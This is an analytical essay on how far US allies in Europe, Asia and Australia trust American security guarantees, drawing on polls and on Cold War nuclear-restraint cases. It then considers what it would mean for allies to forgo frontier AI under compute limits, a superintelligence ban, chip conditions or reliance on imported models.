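Wike and colleagues measure the fall from 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and American help was unusually visible. Measured from 2021, most of the falls are smaller. Sweden's is 31 points instead of 52, Canada's is 33 instead of 48, and South Korea's almost disappears. Hungary's figure rose from 59 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent, and Viktor Orbán, a friend of Trump's, was in power for most of that time.

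In France, Canada and Australia, more people expect American help in a war than call the United States a reliable partner. A Canadian may think that Trump would abandon a trade agreement and still be sure that no president would let a hostile power attack Canada, because the United States would be next. In Poland, more people call the United States reliable than expect its help in a war. Poland has better relations with Washington, but it borders Russia, so an attack is easier to imagine.

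Answers are more negative when poll questions offer less middle ground. When Politico asked in February 2026 whether the United States was a reliable *ally*, 18 per cent of Germans said yes and 50 per cent said no, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation. Pew's figure for Germans who consider the United States reliable is twice as high, partly because it includes people who answered "somewhat reliable". European Pravda's *Poll* (2026) adds that 57 per cent of Canadians considered the United States unreliable, and that even in Britain, the most trusting country surveyed, more people called it unreliable (39 per cent) than reliable (35 per cent).

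In March Politico asked at least 1,000 people in each of six EU countries which powers threatened Europe. On average 36 per cent named the United States and 29 per cent China, as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports* (2026). The gap may partly reflect China's distance from Europe and US demands for Greenland. The answers are weak evidence of whether Europeans expect American help against Russia.

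### Opinion in South Korea, Japan and Australia

South Koreans dislike Trump but have become more confident in the American nuclear guarantee. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, surveyed 1,000 of them from 7 to 11 February 2026 for its report *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026). They rated Trump 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 10, lower than Japan's prime minister. Yet 59 per cent thought the United States would use nuclear weapons if North Korea attacked South Korea with them, 10 points more than a year earlier. Half thought it would do so even if that risked an attack on American territory.

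Asan ran its poll within two weeks of Trump's threat to raise tariffs on South Korean goods again, so the trade dispute doesn't seem to have hurt this expectation. But it is only one poll, and it was taken before the war with Iran began later that month. Specialists sound less sure than the public. CSIS's *The United States–Republic of Korea Alliance*, which came out of a joint project with Asan that winter, describes "new areas of uncertainty" in the alliance.

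Two polls in Japan appear to contradict each other. In a postal survey by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun in early 2025, only 15 per cent of 1,899 respondents thought the United States would genuinely protect Japan in an emergency, while 77 per cent did not (The Asia Business Daily, *Asahi Reports*). A year later, a University of Tokyo project asked 2,146 people online how likely the United States was to intervene if North Korea, Russia or China attacked Japan, and most thought it likely (Goroku, Iida and colleagues, 2026, *UTokyo ROLES Survey*).

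Opinion probably didn't swing that far in a year, since Goroku and colleagues found trust in American intervention relatively stable across their surveys. The word "genuinely" may explain more of the difference, because someone can expect the United States to intervene and still doubt that it would do enough, soon enough, to protect Japan. In similar Asahi polls before Trump's second term, just over 60 per cent of respondents were already sceptical.

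Many Japanese also fear entrapment. When the Tokyo researchers asked people to pick up to three imminent threats to Japan's security, 38 per cent chose being dragged into other countries' wars and 35 per cent chose an attack on Japan. About half saw the United States itself as a threat to some degree. A firmer American commitment might not reassure these people.

Australians' trust in the United States to act responsibly has fallen further than their expectation that it would defend them. The Lowy Institute surveyed 2,013 Australians in March 2026, days after the attack on Iran. Only 31 per cent trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, down from 56 per cent in 2024. Sixty-three per cent expected it to defend Australia, the same share as in 2025 but down from about three-quarters between 2019 and 2022. The share who considered the alliance important to Australia's security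 fell by ten points in two years, to 73 per cent.

A YouGov poll that month for The Australia Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, looks worse for the alliance. Of the 1,502 Australians polled, 59 per cent preferred a more independent foreign policy and 23 per cent preferred a closer alliance with the United States. But respondents could not choose to keep the alliance as it was, so some of the 59 per cent may only have been rejecting a closer one.

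### What governments buy and plan

Polls can't measure reliance, because a government may praise the United States in public while preparing to do without it. Arms purchases show more about reliance than budgets do, but the evidence from them is mixed.

Denmark has the best reason of any country to distrust Washington, but its government has decided to depend on the United States for its air force for decades. In September 2025 it chose a Franco-Italian air-defence system, SAMP/T, over the American Patriot. But in October it said it would buy 16 more American F-35 fighters, which depend on American software and spare parts. In December its military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out using military force, even against allies.

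Other governments have moved further towards European suppliers. Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025. The EU's €150 billion loan scheme for arms purchases, SAFE, limits the share of components from outside Europe to 35 per cent. Voters mostly approve. Of the 15 countries in ECFR's poll, only Poland had a majority for buying more American weapons (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Orders will lag behind opinion because an air force can't replace its fighters in a year or two.

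Europe's defence plans have changed faster than its forces. In June 2026, the EU's security research institute set out how Europe could deter Russia with "much less US assistance" (EUISS 2026). CER's *Rearming Europe for deterrence* (2026) listed capability gaps that Europeans would have to fill quickly. A third paper that month, ECFR's *Making defence European again*, called for Europe to be able to act "without America if it comes to that". These are researchers' proposals, which governments have not adopted as a whole.

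Europeans are much less willing to pay for such plans than to endorse them. In ECFR's poll, 63 per cent of Italians, 59 per cent of Austrians and 56 per cent of Germans opposed cutting other public spending to fund defence. Opinion was almost evenly split on replacing NATO with a Europe-only organisation, with 29 per cent in favour and 28 per cent against.

Even if most allies think the United States would leave them to fight alone, they can sensibly keep relying on it if they see little risk of war. In YouGov's seven countries, only 5 to 9 per cent of respondents thought a full-scale attack on their own country was very likely within ten years.

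### French deterrence and talk of national bombs

Nuclear weapons are the part of American protection that allies would find hardest to replace. In March 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a policy he called "forward deterrence". France would enlarge its arsenal of about 290 warheads and let European partners join its nuclear exercises and temporarily host its nuclear-capable aircraft. Eight countries agreed to take part: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Only the French president would decide whether to use the weapons.

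Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands hedged by joining the French scheme while still hosting American nuclear bombs. France's nuclear threat is more believable than that of the United States because France is closer to Russia and would find it harder to stay out of a European war. But a French president would still have to risk a nuclear strike on Paris to defend Warsaw. France also has a far smaller arsenal than the United States, and its presidential election due in 2027 makes its commitment less certain.

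Few European politicians have asked for a national bomb. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look at options related to nuclear weapons, but the country has since focused on the French scheme. More Europeans favour than oppose a nuclear deterrent that doesn't depend on the United States, except in Hungary and Austria, according to Smeltz's (2026) review of recent polls for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack*.

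The South Korean public supports developing nuclear weapons far more than the government does. Asan found that a record 80 per cent were in favour. The same poll showed rising confidence in the American nuclear guarantee, so support for a bomb can't be a simple measure of doubt. Toby Dalton, Karl Friedhoff and Lami Kim reported in 2022 that support was, if anything, higher among people who trusted the American commitment. Some South Koreans may want a bomb for prestige, or to match North Korea's whatever the United States does.

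Support for a South Korean nuclear bomb is also weaker than the 80 per cent figure suggests. It fell to 63 per cent when Asan mentioned international sanctions, and to 52 per cent when it mentioned that American troops might leave. In a survey described in Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*, which predates Trump's return, only 34 per cent of South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders, who know more about those risks, favoured a bomb. President Lee Jae-myung has ruled one out.

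In December 2025 an official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government then reaffirmed its policy against them. The Tokyo researchers found more than half of the Japanese public reluctant or opposed. In Australia 39 per cent favour acquiring nuclear weapons, only three points more than in 2022, so the loss of trust in the United States since then has barely increased support for them.

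### The case that confidence will recover

Charles Kupchan, a Georgetown political scientist who handled European affairs in Barack Obama's White House, argues that the alliance will outlast Trump. Most Europeans seem to agree. DW's *Only 1 in 10 Europeans see US as an ally* (2026) reports that a majority in every country ECFR polled except Bulgaria expected relations to improve once Trump leaves office. Smeltz reports a slightly weaker result, with only pluralities in Poland, Estonia and Hungary, and notes that 17 to 36 per cent across the countries reviewed thought the damage might last.

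Those who expect allied confidence to recover have good precedents. German opinion of the United States has recovered quickly each time a less disliked president took over. In 2007, late in George W. Bush's presidency, 27 per cent of Germans told Pew that the United States took the interests of countries like theirs into account. In 2009, under Obama, 54 per cent did. The figure was 19 per cent in 2018 under Trump and 60 per cent in 2023 under Biden, and it is now down to 23 per cent.

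American voters also support the alliance more than their president does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, and 61 per cent said staying in NATO was at least moderately important. Majorities of both parties think the alliance strengthens the United States, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (2026). In *Americans are not giving up on NATO*, Hoff (2026) found a "broad and resilient" base of support in a Reagan Institute survey taken weeks before the Ankara summit. In YouGov's survey, 65 to 73 per cent of Americans were willing to come to the aid of Britain, France, Germany, Poland or Australia.

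A president who abandoned an ally would therefore defy most voters, and a later one could renew the commitment without much resistance at home. The parties do differ on how much to do. The Chicago Council found that 44 per cent of Democrats but only 7 per cent of Republicans wanted to increase the American commitment to NATO. Americans have also become less confident in their allies. In another of the Council's polls, 47 per cent expected European allies to help defend the United States, down from 62 per cent a year earlier.

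Even if Kupchan is right about the alliance, allies are still right to hedge. The Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* (2026) shows that, across 23 countries, feelings towards the United States increasingly follow feelings towards its president. Those feelings are therefore likely to recover after 2029, but the following election could undo the recovery.

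An ally making a decision that will bind it for twenty years has to estimate the chance that a US president in that time would not fight for its allies, because an enemy could wait for that president's term to attack. If the chance is one in five each term (an invented figure), the chance of five terms in a row without such a president is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

### Which allies doubt most

Public doubt is deepest in western and northern Europe and in Canada. Fewer than a third of people in France, Sweden and Spain call the United States a reliable partner. Germany hosts more American troops than any other country in Europe, yet it is the only country in YouGov's survey where more people expect to fight without the United States than with it. Danes and Canadians have an extra reason for doubt, since Trump has talked of taking Danish territory and absorbing Canada.

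Trust has held up better in Poland, South Korea and Japan, which have some of the most dangerous neighbours. People there may see that the United States has stronger reasons to fight for them. They may also be reluctant to doubt a protector they can't easily replace. The polls can't separate these explanations, and the second would mean trust in these countries is weaker than it looks.

Few allies doubt American strength. In IGA's survey, between 64 and 76 per cent of British, French and German respondents named military might as the main source of American power. Europeans mostly doubt that this president would use that might to defend them, while Australians and many Japanese worry about what he might do with it. No allied government has left its treaty, asked American troops to leave or announced its own nuclear weapons programme, but several in Europe are now paying for a second source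 of protection.

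## Protection in exchange for nuclear restraint

Since the 1950s, the United States has promised to defend its allies and has expected them, in return, not to build nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, a 2026 report on whether Washington should let some allies acquire nuclear weapons, calls this arrangement a "Grand Bargain". Most allies formalized their side of it in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The NPT does not mention American protection, so the two promises are not legally linked, although they depend on each other in practice.

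Britain and France are the only current US treaty allies with nuclear weapons, so the bargain appears to have worked. But protection did not stop other countries from wanting them. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy that 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued the bomb during the Cold War. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, a history of how alliances affected the spread of nuclear weapons, writes that by the 1970s 5 of 14 NATO allies had at least considered acquiring nuclear weapons, compared with 1 of 7 members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

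West Germany and South Korea are especially useful cases. Both hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons while they looked into building nuclear weapons of their own, and both eventually joined the NPT. Scholars disagree about how much the United States was responsible for that outcome.

### West Germany, 1954–1969

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, as part of the deal that restored its sovereignty and brought it into NATO. The promise did not cover weapons made abroad with other countries. In 1961 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told President Kennedy that it held only as long as circumstances stayed the same.

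Adenauer had reason to worry about American plans, because Eisenhower's government wanted to save money by relying more on nuclear weapons and less on soldiers. In 1955 a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war over alliance territory in which West Germany suffered more than five million casualties. Adenauer could accept the American strategy as long as American troops stayed in Germany. In July 1956, the New York Times reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The administration tried to counter the report, but Adenauer wrote to the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would be gone within four years at the latest, but tens of thousands of them are still in Germany seventy years later.

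In October 1956 Adenauer moved his minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to the defence ministry. By December 1957 West Germany had quietly begun a project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. Doing the work in France would have let West Germany keep to the letter of its 1954 promise. The project lasted about six months, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France and cancelled it in June 1958. West Germany's one known attempt at a bomb therefore ended because of a French decision, not American pressure.

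After that, West Germany hedged by telling American officials in private that it did not want nuclear weapons, while avoiding a binding commitment and building up a civilian nuclear industry. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years the country's power stations could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

The main American offer was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several member countries. It would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons without a bomb of its own. West Germany was the only ally that really wanted it. Britain and France would not support it, and the Soviet Union came to reject any non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. President Johnson's government quietly dropped the idea in the winter of 1964–65. West Germany instead got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning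 Group, where countries without nuclear weapons could discuss strategy but not decide it. Miller thinks that dropping the fleet undermined American assurances and led West Germany to show interest in nuclear weapons again.

The United States also had trouble using its troops as leverage. Stationing them in Germany cost it $749 million in foreign exchange in 1962, and it wanted West Germany to offset this by buying American arms. In October 1963 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, privately told the German defence minister that the six American divisions would stay only if West Germany paid. The next day he publicly promised that they would stay for as long as they were needed. West Germany signed agreements but fell behind, paying $267 million of the $1.14 billion it owed in the first year of the 1964 agreement. A threat to leave over nuclear weapons might have been more persuasive than one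 over money, but it would have been just as awkward to carry out with the Soviet army across the border.

Many West German politicians disliked the NPT because it would permanently divide countries into those with nuclear weapons and those without. Its opponents called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension". The government also feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets when they visited nuclear plants. Washington and Moscow made several concessions. Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy body, would enforce the treaty's controls in West Germany. The treaty would initially last 25 years. The United States also accepted that a future federal Europe could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

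Even then the chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, did not sign, partly because Strauss threatened to resign and bring down the coalition. Willy Brandt replaced him in October 1969 and signed on 28 November. Brandt was pursuing better relations with Eastern Europe, a policy known as Ostpolitik, and the Soviet bloc regarded a German signature as a test of whether he meant it. The Nixon administration had mostly kept out of the matter, and one American document attributed the progress to an "absence of pressure". The West German parliament ratified the treaty in 1975.

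Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that the United States may have needed to threaten abandonment to get West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His argument relies heavily on a February 1968 meeting between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kiesinger. Rostow warned that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed. Lanoszka replies that West Germany had already decided against a bomb, and that Barzel left the threat out of his memo to Kiesinger about the meeting. Rostow's warning is unlikely to explain the signature, which came 21 months later under a different chancellor who had his own reasons to sign.

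Gerzhoy's more general claim about dependence is better supported. In mid-1968 Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr wrote that West Germany could not risk acting alone against its allies, and that straining relations with its American protector was especially serious. Kiesinger said in 1969 that in the end there was nothing one could do against a superpower. Both men understood the possible consequences of refusal, and they seem not to have needed Rostow to explain them.

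### South Korea from 1968 to about 1980

South Korea's doubts are easier to date. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee at his residence, and about a week later North Korea captured the American navy ship Pueblo. In 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane. The United States did not strike back in either year. Park had about 50,000 soldiers fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam, and his government believed this would keep American troops in Korea.

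In August 1969 Nixon told Park that "we will not reduce commitments". Within months he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that it was time to halve the American presence in Korea. The eventual cut was smaller, from 61,000 troops to about 40,000, but Park called the announcement a "profound shock" and asked for a five-year delay. In August 1970 Vice President Spiro Agnew made things worse by telling a press conference in Seoul that all the troops would leave within five years. At the same time, Nixon was trying to improve relations with China, North Korea's ally.

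South Korea set up two agencies in the early 1970s to look into nuclear weapons and began a secret programme, Project 890, in 1972. The United States had cut its troops in the country by a third but had hardly changed the number of nuclear weapons it kept there. This is important evidence for Lanoszka's view that allies judge a nuclear guarantee mainly by the American soldiers on their territory.

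South Korea's programme depended on foreign suppliers. It signed contracts with a French company to design a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and with a Belgian company for facilities to make nuclear fuel. It also sought a Canadian research reactor well suited to producing plutonium. In 1974 most of the programme was still only planned.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and American officials began to look more closely at other countries' nuclear purchases. They pressed France and Canada not to help South Korea. They also told Seoul that it could lose American technology and loans for the civilian nuclear power stations its fast-growing industry needed. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975. That December the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked whether it was prepared to risk American help with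 its power stations and its wider security partnership with the United States. In January 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant.

The problem returned under the next president, Jimmy Carter, who had campaigned on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. South Korea already had that umbrella, and the ambassador complained to Washington about the ignorance of senior people in Seoul. The remark makes more sense if the scientist was judging American protection by the troops that were about to leave.

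In 1979 Carter gave up his plan to withdraw US ground troops from South Korea. That October the head of South Korea's intelligence service shot President Park dead. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who then took power, needed American recognition and by most accounts closed down what was left of the weapons work. South Korean scientists still did plutonium research in the early 1980s, in breach of international safeguards. The United States pressured South Korea into stopping the main programme within about two years of discovering it, but ending the country's interest in nuclear weapons took much longer and may have required a change of government.

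### Britain and France

Britain's hydrogen bomb is a better test of American protection than its first bomb, which it chose to build before NATO existed. The government decided to develop a hydrogen bomb in 1954, partly because it feared American recklessness. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, quotes a cabinet minister, Lord Salisbury, who thought that only a country with such weapons could restrain "impatient elements in Washington" from starting a world war. Because he feared that America would start a war, a firmer American promise to fight would not have reassured him.

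Doubt about the American guarantee played a large part in France's decision to build nuclear weapons. After the Suez crisis of 1956, French leaders also doubted that the United States would respect their interests in disputes short of war. France tested its first bomb in 1960. According to Lanoszka, France, unlike Britain, can maintain its weapons without American technology. Britain came to rely on American missiles, and when the United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Britain had to negotiate for Polaris instead.

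Britain and France refused nuclear restraint, but the United States did not punish either for long. It sold Britain the Polaris missiles and, according to CSIS, secretly gave France technical help in the 1970s. West Germans noticed how lightly the two countries were treated. A 1962 State Department report concluded that Adenauer's reservation about changing circumstances came mainly from a worry that West Germany would rank below Britain and France.

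### Guarantees, threats and dependence

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical comparison of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It finds that guarantees make protected states significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Lanoszka cites two other statistical studies with weaker results. In one, protection discouraged states from taking a nuclear programme further but made little difference to whether they had one. In the other, alliances correlated only weakly with the spread of nuclear weapons.

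Part of the problem is deciding which countries have a guarantee. Sukin points out that the standard list of defence pacts leaves out South Korea's treaty because the Korean War never formally ended. Some studies also count American pacts with Latin American countries from 1945, which did not involve a nuclear guarantee. The United States also tends to protect countries in danger, which have the most reason to want a bomb, so a simple comparison of countries with and without guarantees would make guarantees look less effective than they are. Studying the timing of events within one country avoids some of these problems, and in South Korea it supports Bleek and Lorber. The country had a guarantee throughout, but its interest in the bomb rose when the guarantee looked weaker.

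Gerzhoy, as Miller explains, assumes that a country in a dangerous place can never be sure its protector will still defend it in twenty years, so it will want nuclear weapons however strong the guarantee looks today. To stop it, the protector must threaten to abandon the ally if it builds them and promise to keep protecting it if it doesn't. This works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's military help. Lanoszka finds it paradoxical that fear of abandonment would make an ally want a bomb, yet more of the same fear would make it give the bomb up.

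A simple example suggests that both can be right. Suppose an ally rates its safety from 0 to 100, and without a bomb its score equals the percentage chance of American help. A bomb would close 40 per cent of the gap between that score and 100, but building it would take off 5 points. If the ally expects help with 80 per cent probability whatever it does, it scores 80 without the bomb and 83 with it (80 + 8 − 5), so it builds. If Washington threatens to leave should the ally build, and the ally thinks building would cut the chance of help to 30 per cent, it would score only 53 with the bomb (30 + 28 − 5) and still 80 without it, so it gives up the bomb.

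But the threat may also convince the ally that the United States wants to leave anyway. If the ally sees only a 50 per cent chance of help even when it complies, complying scores 50 and it builds nuclear weapons after all. The threat therefore needs to come with a believable promise of protection, as Gerzhoy himself says. Miller's main criticism is that Gerzhoy does not specify what that promise must include, such as how many troops and what kind of say in nuclear planning.

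Economic penalties have an advantage here because they can work without changing whether the ally expects help in a war. Suppose an ally puts the chance of help at 50 per cent whether or not it builds a bomb. Building scores 65 and complying scores 50, so it builds. If sanctions increase the bomb's drawbacks from 5 points to 25, the score for building falls to 45 and the ally stops, even though it still puts the chance of help at 50 per cent.

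Lanoszka argues that this is the most useful tool once a programme has started, but that preventing one is much better. A government that begins a weapons programme has usually considered and accepted the risks. The protector then has to restore trust in its guarantee while its reasons for weakening it remain. Nixon could not easily promise Park that the troops would stay when he had just decided to withdraw a third of them.

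The contrast between the two main cases supports this view. South Korea was poor and needed American reactors and loans, and it gave way quickly. West Germany had become rich enough by the 1960s to resist, and Washington had to make concessions and wait. But the cases differ in other ways. South Korea's programme was primitive, and American officials cared more about proliferation after India's nuclear test. Miller's own research suggests that the United States had no reputation for punishing such programmes until the 1970s, so West Germany may not have expected harsh pressure. Sneider's warning also combined the economic and military threats, so it is impossible to say which worked.

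Taiwan's case shows the limits of these tools. Taiwan also depended heavily on the United States, which made it stop its nuclear weapons work in the 1970s, but it started again in the 1980s.

### Can a strong guarantee backfire?

All of these explanations assume that an ally would be content if it were sure of American help. Sukin thinks that the surer an ally is that the United States would use nuclear weapons, the more it may fear being caught in a nuclear war. It may then want stronger forces of its own, to gain influence over the United States or depend on it less. This is a fear of entrapment, but the ally fears American escalation in a conflict over its own security rather than being drawn into a war about something else.

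To test the idea, Sukin surveyed 1,233 people in Britain in April and May 2021. Each read one version of a story about an imagined Russian attack on a NATO member, which described an American response, either nuclear or conventional, as very likely or very unlikely. They then said whether they approved of more investment in Britain's nuclear weapons. Approval was 36 per cent among those who read that a nuclear response was likely, 33 per cent among those who read that it was unlikely, and 30 per cent among those who read that a conventional response was likely.

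These differences are small, and the main effect is statistically significant at the usual level only when Sukin controls for people's views on foreign policy. Britain also already has nuclear weapons, and approving of better ones is a much smaller step than acquiring a first bomb. Still, the survey gives some support to the theory's reasoning, since 51 per cent of respondents trusted the United States with nuclear weapons only a little or not at all. Its results also fit the South Korean polls in which people who trusted the American guarantee were, if anything, keener on a national bomb.

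The safer conclusion is that a firmer guarantee did not make Britons want fewer weapons. Whether it made them want more is still uncertain.

### What European specialists say they would want

Governments seldom reveal what would make them build nuclear weapons, and the United States has usually avoided pressing allies that looked likely to build them. The historical cases are therefore a biased sample. A survey can avoid this problem by asking every respondent about the same situations. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy specialists from 16 European NATO members answered such a survey. About a fifth were serving officials, and another three in ten had worked in government.

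Respondents rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), then rated it again in several imagined situations. In two of these, the American president abandoned the country whatever it did, announcing in one that the United States would not defend it and in the other that all American troops there would leave. In a third, the president threatened not to defend the country unless it spent more on defence. In the last, the country doubled its defence spending over five years without any American threat.

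| Situation | Average support for acquiring nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| None | 1.88 |
| Own country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| Conditional threat over defence spending | 2.18 |
| Unconditional sign of abandonment | 2.35 |

Unconditional signs of abandonment raised support by about half a point on a five-point scale. The conditional threat raised it by 0.3, and doubling defence spending had an effect barely distinguishable from chance. The difference from the conditional threat is statistically reliable for a flat refusal to defend the country, but not for a troop withdrawal. When the specialists judged what their governments would do, they again thought a nuclear programme more likely after an unconditional sign than after a conditional threat.

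Nearly half of the respondents named the alliance with the United States as the most important reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. Other common reasons were international norms and national identity. Before respondents were given any scenario, 76 per cent opposed their country acquiring nuclear weapons, and Lithuania was the only country whose respondents were neutral on average. Most respondents remained opposed even when asked to imagine the US president saying that the United States would not defend them.

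The survey's sample of 110 people is too small to show much about any single country. The respondents also had a motive to exaggerate, because a European official who wants American troops to stay might suggest that their departure would lead to a bomb. If they did exaggerate, the true effects are even smaller. But they answered before Trump's second term, when abandonment was easier to treat as hypothetical. In the earlier survey of South Korean elites, a majority said they would favour a bomb if an "America First" policy that belittled allies returned to the White House. That policy has returned, but South Korea's government still rules out a bomb.

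The practical advice for Washington is to make its threats conditional. *Achieving burden sharing* (2025), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, also says that allies may be more likely to want nuclear weapons if the United States withdraws than if it makes its help conditional, though it adds that this danger may never materialise. But Germany, which lost American troops in 2026 despite its higher spending, might reasonably treat the next conditional threat as unconditional.

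### Lessons that could carry over to another technology

The lesson about timing seems the easiest to apply to frontier AI, because it depends on how governments behave rather than on nuclear technology. An ally that accepts restraint before it has a programme gives up only the option of starting one. Once a programme exists, the ally has to close laboratories, cancel contracts and overrule the ministers who backed them, so an offer that would have been enough earlier may be far too small.

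The United States had leverage over South Korea because it supplied things South Korea could not easily get elsewhere. Washington still needed France and Canada to cooperate, so a protector must be the only supplier or bring in the others. This leverage can also run out. By the mid-1970s, West Germany was selling sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil over American objections. Lessons from South Korea in 1975 may therefore not apply to a rich ally with advanced industry.

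Both countries kept civilian reactors, and West Germany could also enrich uranium and extract plutonium. Letting an ally keep the profitable part of a technology makes restraint much easier to accept, but it also lets the ally develop the dangerous part sooner if it changes its mind. How well this works for another technology depends on whether anyone can separate its peaceful uses from its dangerous ones and verify that they stay separate.

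West German politicians objected to the NPT partly because it would put their country in a lower class of states, and money or troops could not fully resolve that objection. A time limit on the treaty and the use of European inspectors helped, as did a change of government that Washington could not have arranged. Australia gave up its interest in nuclear weapons when the Labor Party came to power. An ally's restraint is therefore weak evidence that it gave up nuclear weapons in return for protection.

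The lesson that protection can replace a weapon may not apply to other technologies at all. An American nuclear umbrella deters attack roughly as a national bomb would, but an ally that wants another technology for income or prestige would still want it even with a perfect security guarantee.

The exchange also requires the protector to keep wanting its allies to forgo nuclear weapons. Of the 42 American specialists CSIS interviewed for its report, 21 opposed letting allies acquire them, but 19 said opinion had become more favourable to the idea over the past five to ten years. Elbridge Colby, who had raised the idea in his writing before he joined the Pentagon, now says the United States would "strenuously oppose" it.

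## What forgoing frontier AI would mean for an ally

Washington openly asked its allies to sign the NPT, but no US government appears to have formally asked an ally to forgo frontier AI. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Trump administration has instead criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry of its own, while blocking allies from the most powerful American models.

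The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the closest the United States came to making allies forgo frontier AI. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

The request therefore exists mostly in researchers' proposals, which differ considerably. Some would require an ally to stop training large models, while others would only require it to accept safety rules in return for chips. Some would also bind the United States.

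### Four versions of the request

The simplest way to forgo frontier AI is to limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This limit is convenient because developers know roughly how many operations they will need before training, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

How much an ally gives up depends on how low the limit on training compute is. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That year the US government required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a ban at that level, most allies would have given up nothing at the time. A ban at 10²⁴, a hundred times lower, would have stopped the French company Mistral from making models like those it was already selling.

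A fixed limit also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what would have taken 81 (3⁴) times as much computing at the start, or nearly 10²⁶ FLOP. The ally could build much better models than when it signed, though it would still trail a country with no limit. Holding its abilities constant would require repeatedly lowering the limit or also restricting research into algorithms.

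A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, would apply to everyone, including the United States. An ally would be giving up something nobody has yet, and the United States would give up the most because it is ahead. An essay in Persuasion argues that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an international ban. If the American law came first, allies would see the United States restrain itself before they had to promise to do the same. The NPT did not offer them that, because it let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

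A chip regime with conditions doesn't forbid frontier training, but it lets a country buy advanced chips in quantity only if the country follows agreed safety rules.

Allies might also forgo frontier AI without any agreement, because everyone expects them to buy American models rather than build their own. Chatham House describes a scenario in which states commit fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. In *Import Imperatives*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued that middle powers, meaning countries less powerful than the United States and China, are very unlikely to build frontier models and should negotiate good terms for importing them. The research group Forethought also advises middle powers not to try to build them, because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

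The case for buying frontier AI from the US looked stronger before June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026). In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht wrote that Washington had not seriously considered the effect on allies. Leicht now wants a group of allied democracies to build frontier models together. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is less than the $139 billion rise in allied defence spending in 2025. Allies could therefore raise the money, but they would also need chips and researchers.

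| Version | What the ally keeps | What it loses | Does it bind the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit for allies only | Use of American models; smaller training runs | Frontier models of its own | No |
| Ban on superintelligence for everyone | Existing models; specialised tools | Any chance of reaching superintelligence, and probably large training runs | Yes |
| Chips with conditions | The right to train frontier models under agreed rules | The freedom to set its own rules | Yes, if it accepts the same rules |
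| Buying instead of building | The legal right to start a programme later | The staff and experience to start one quickly | No |

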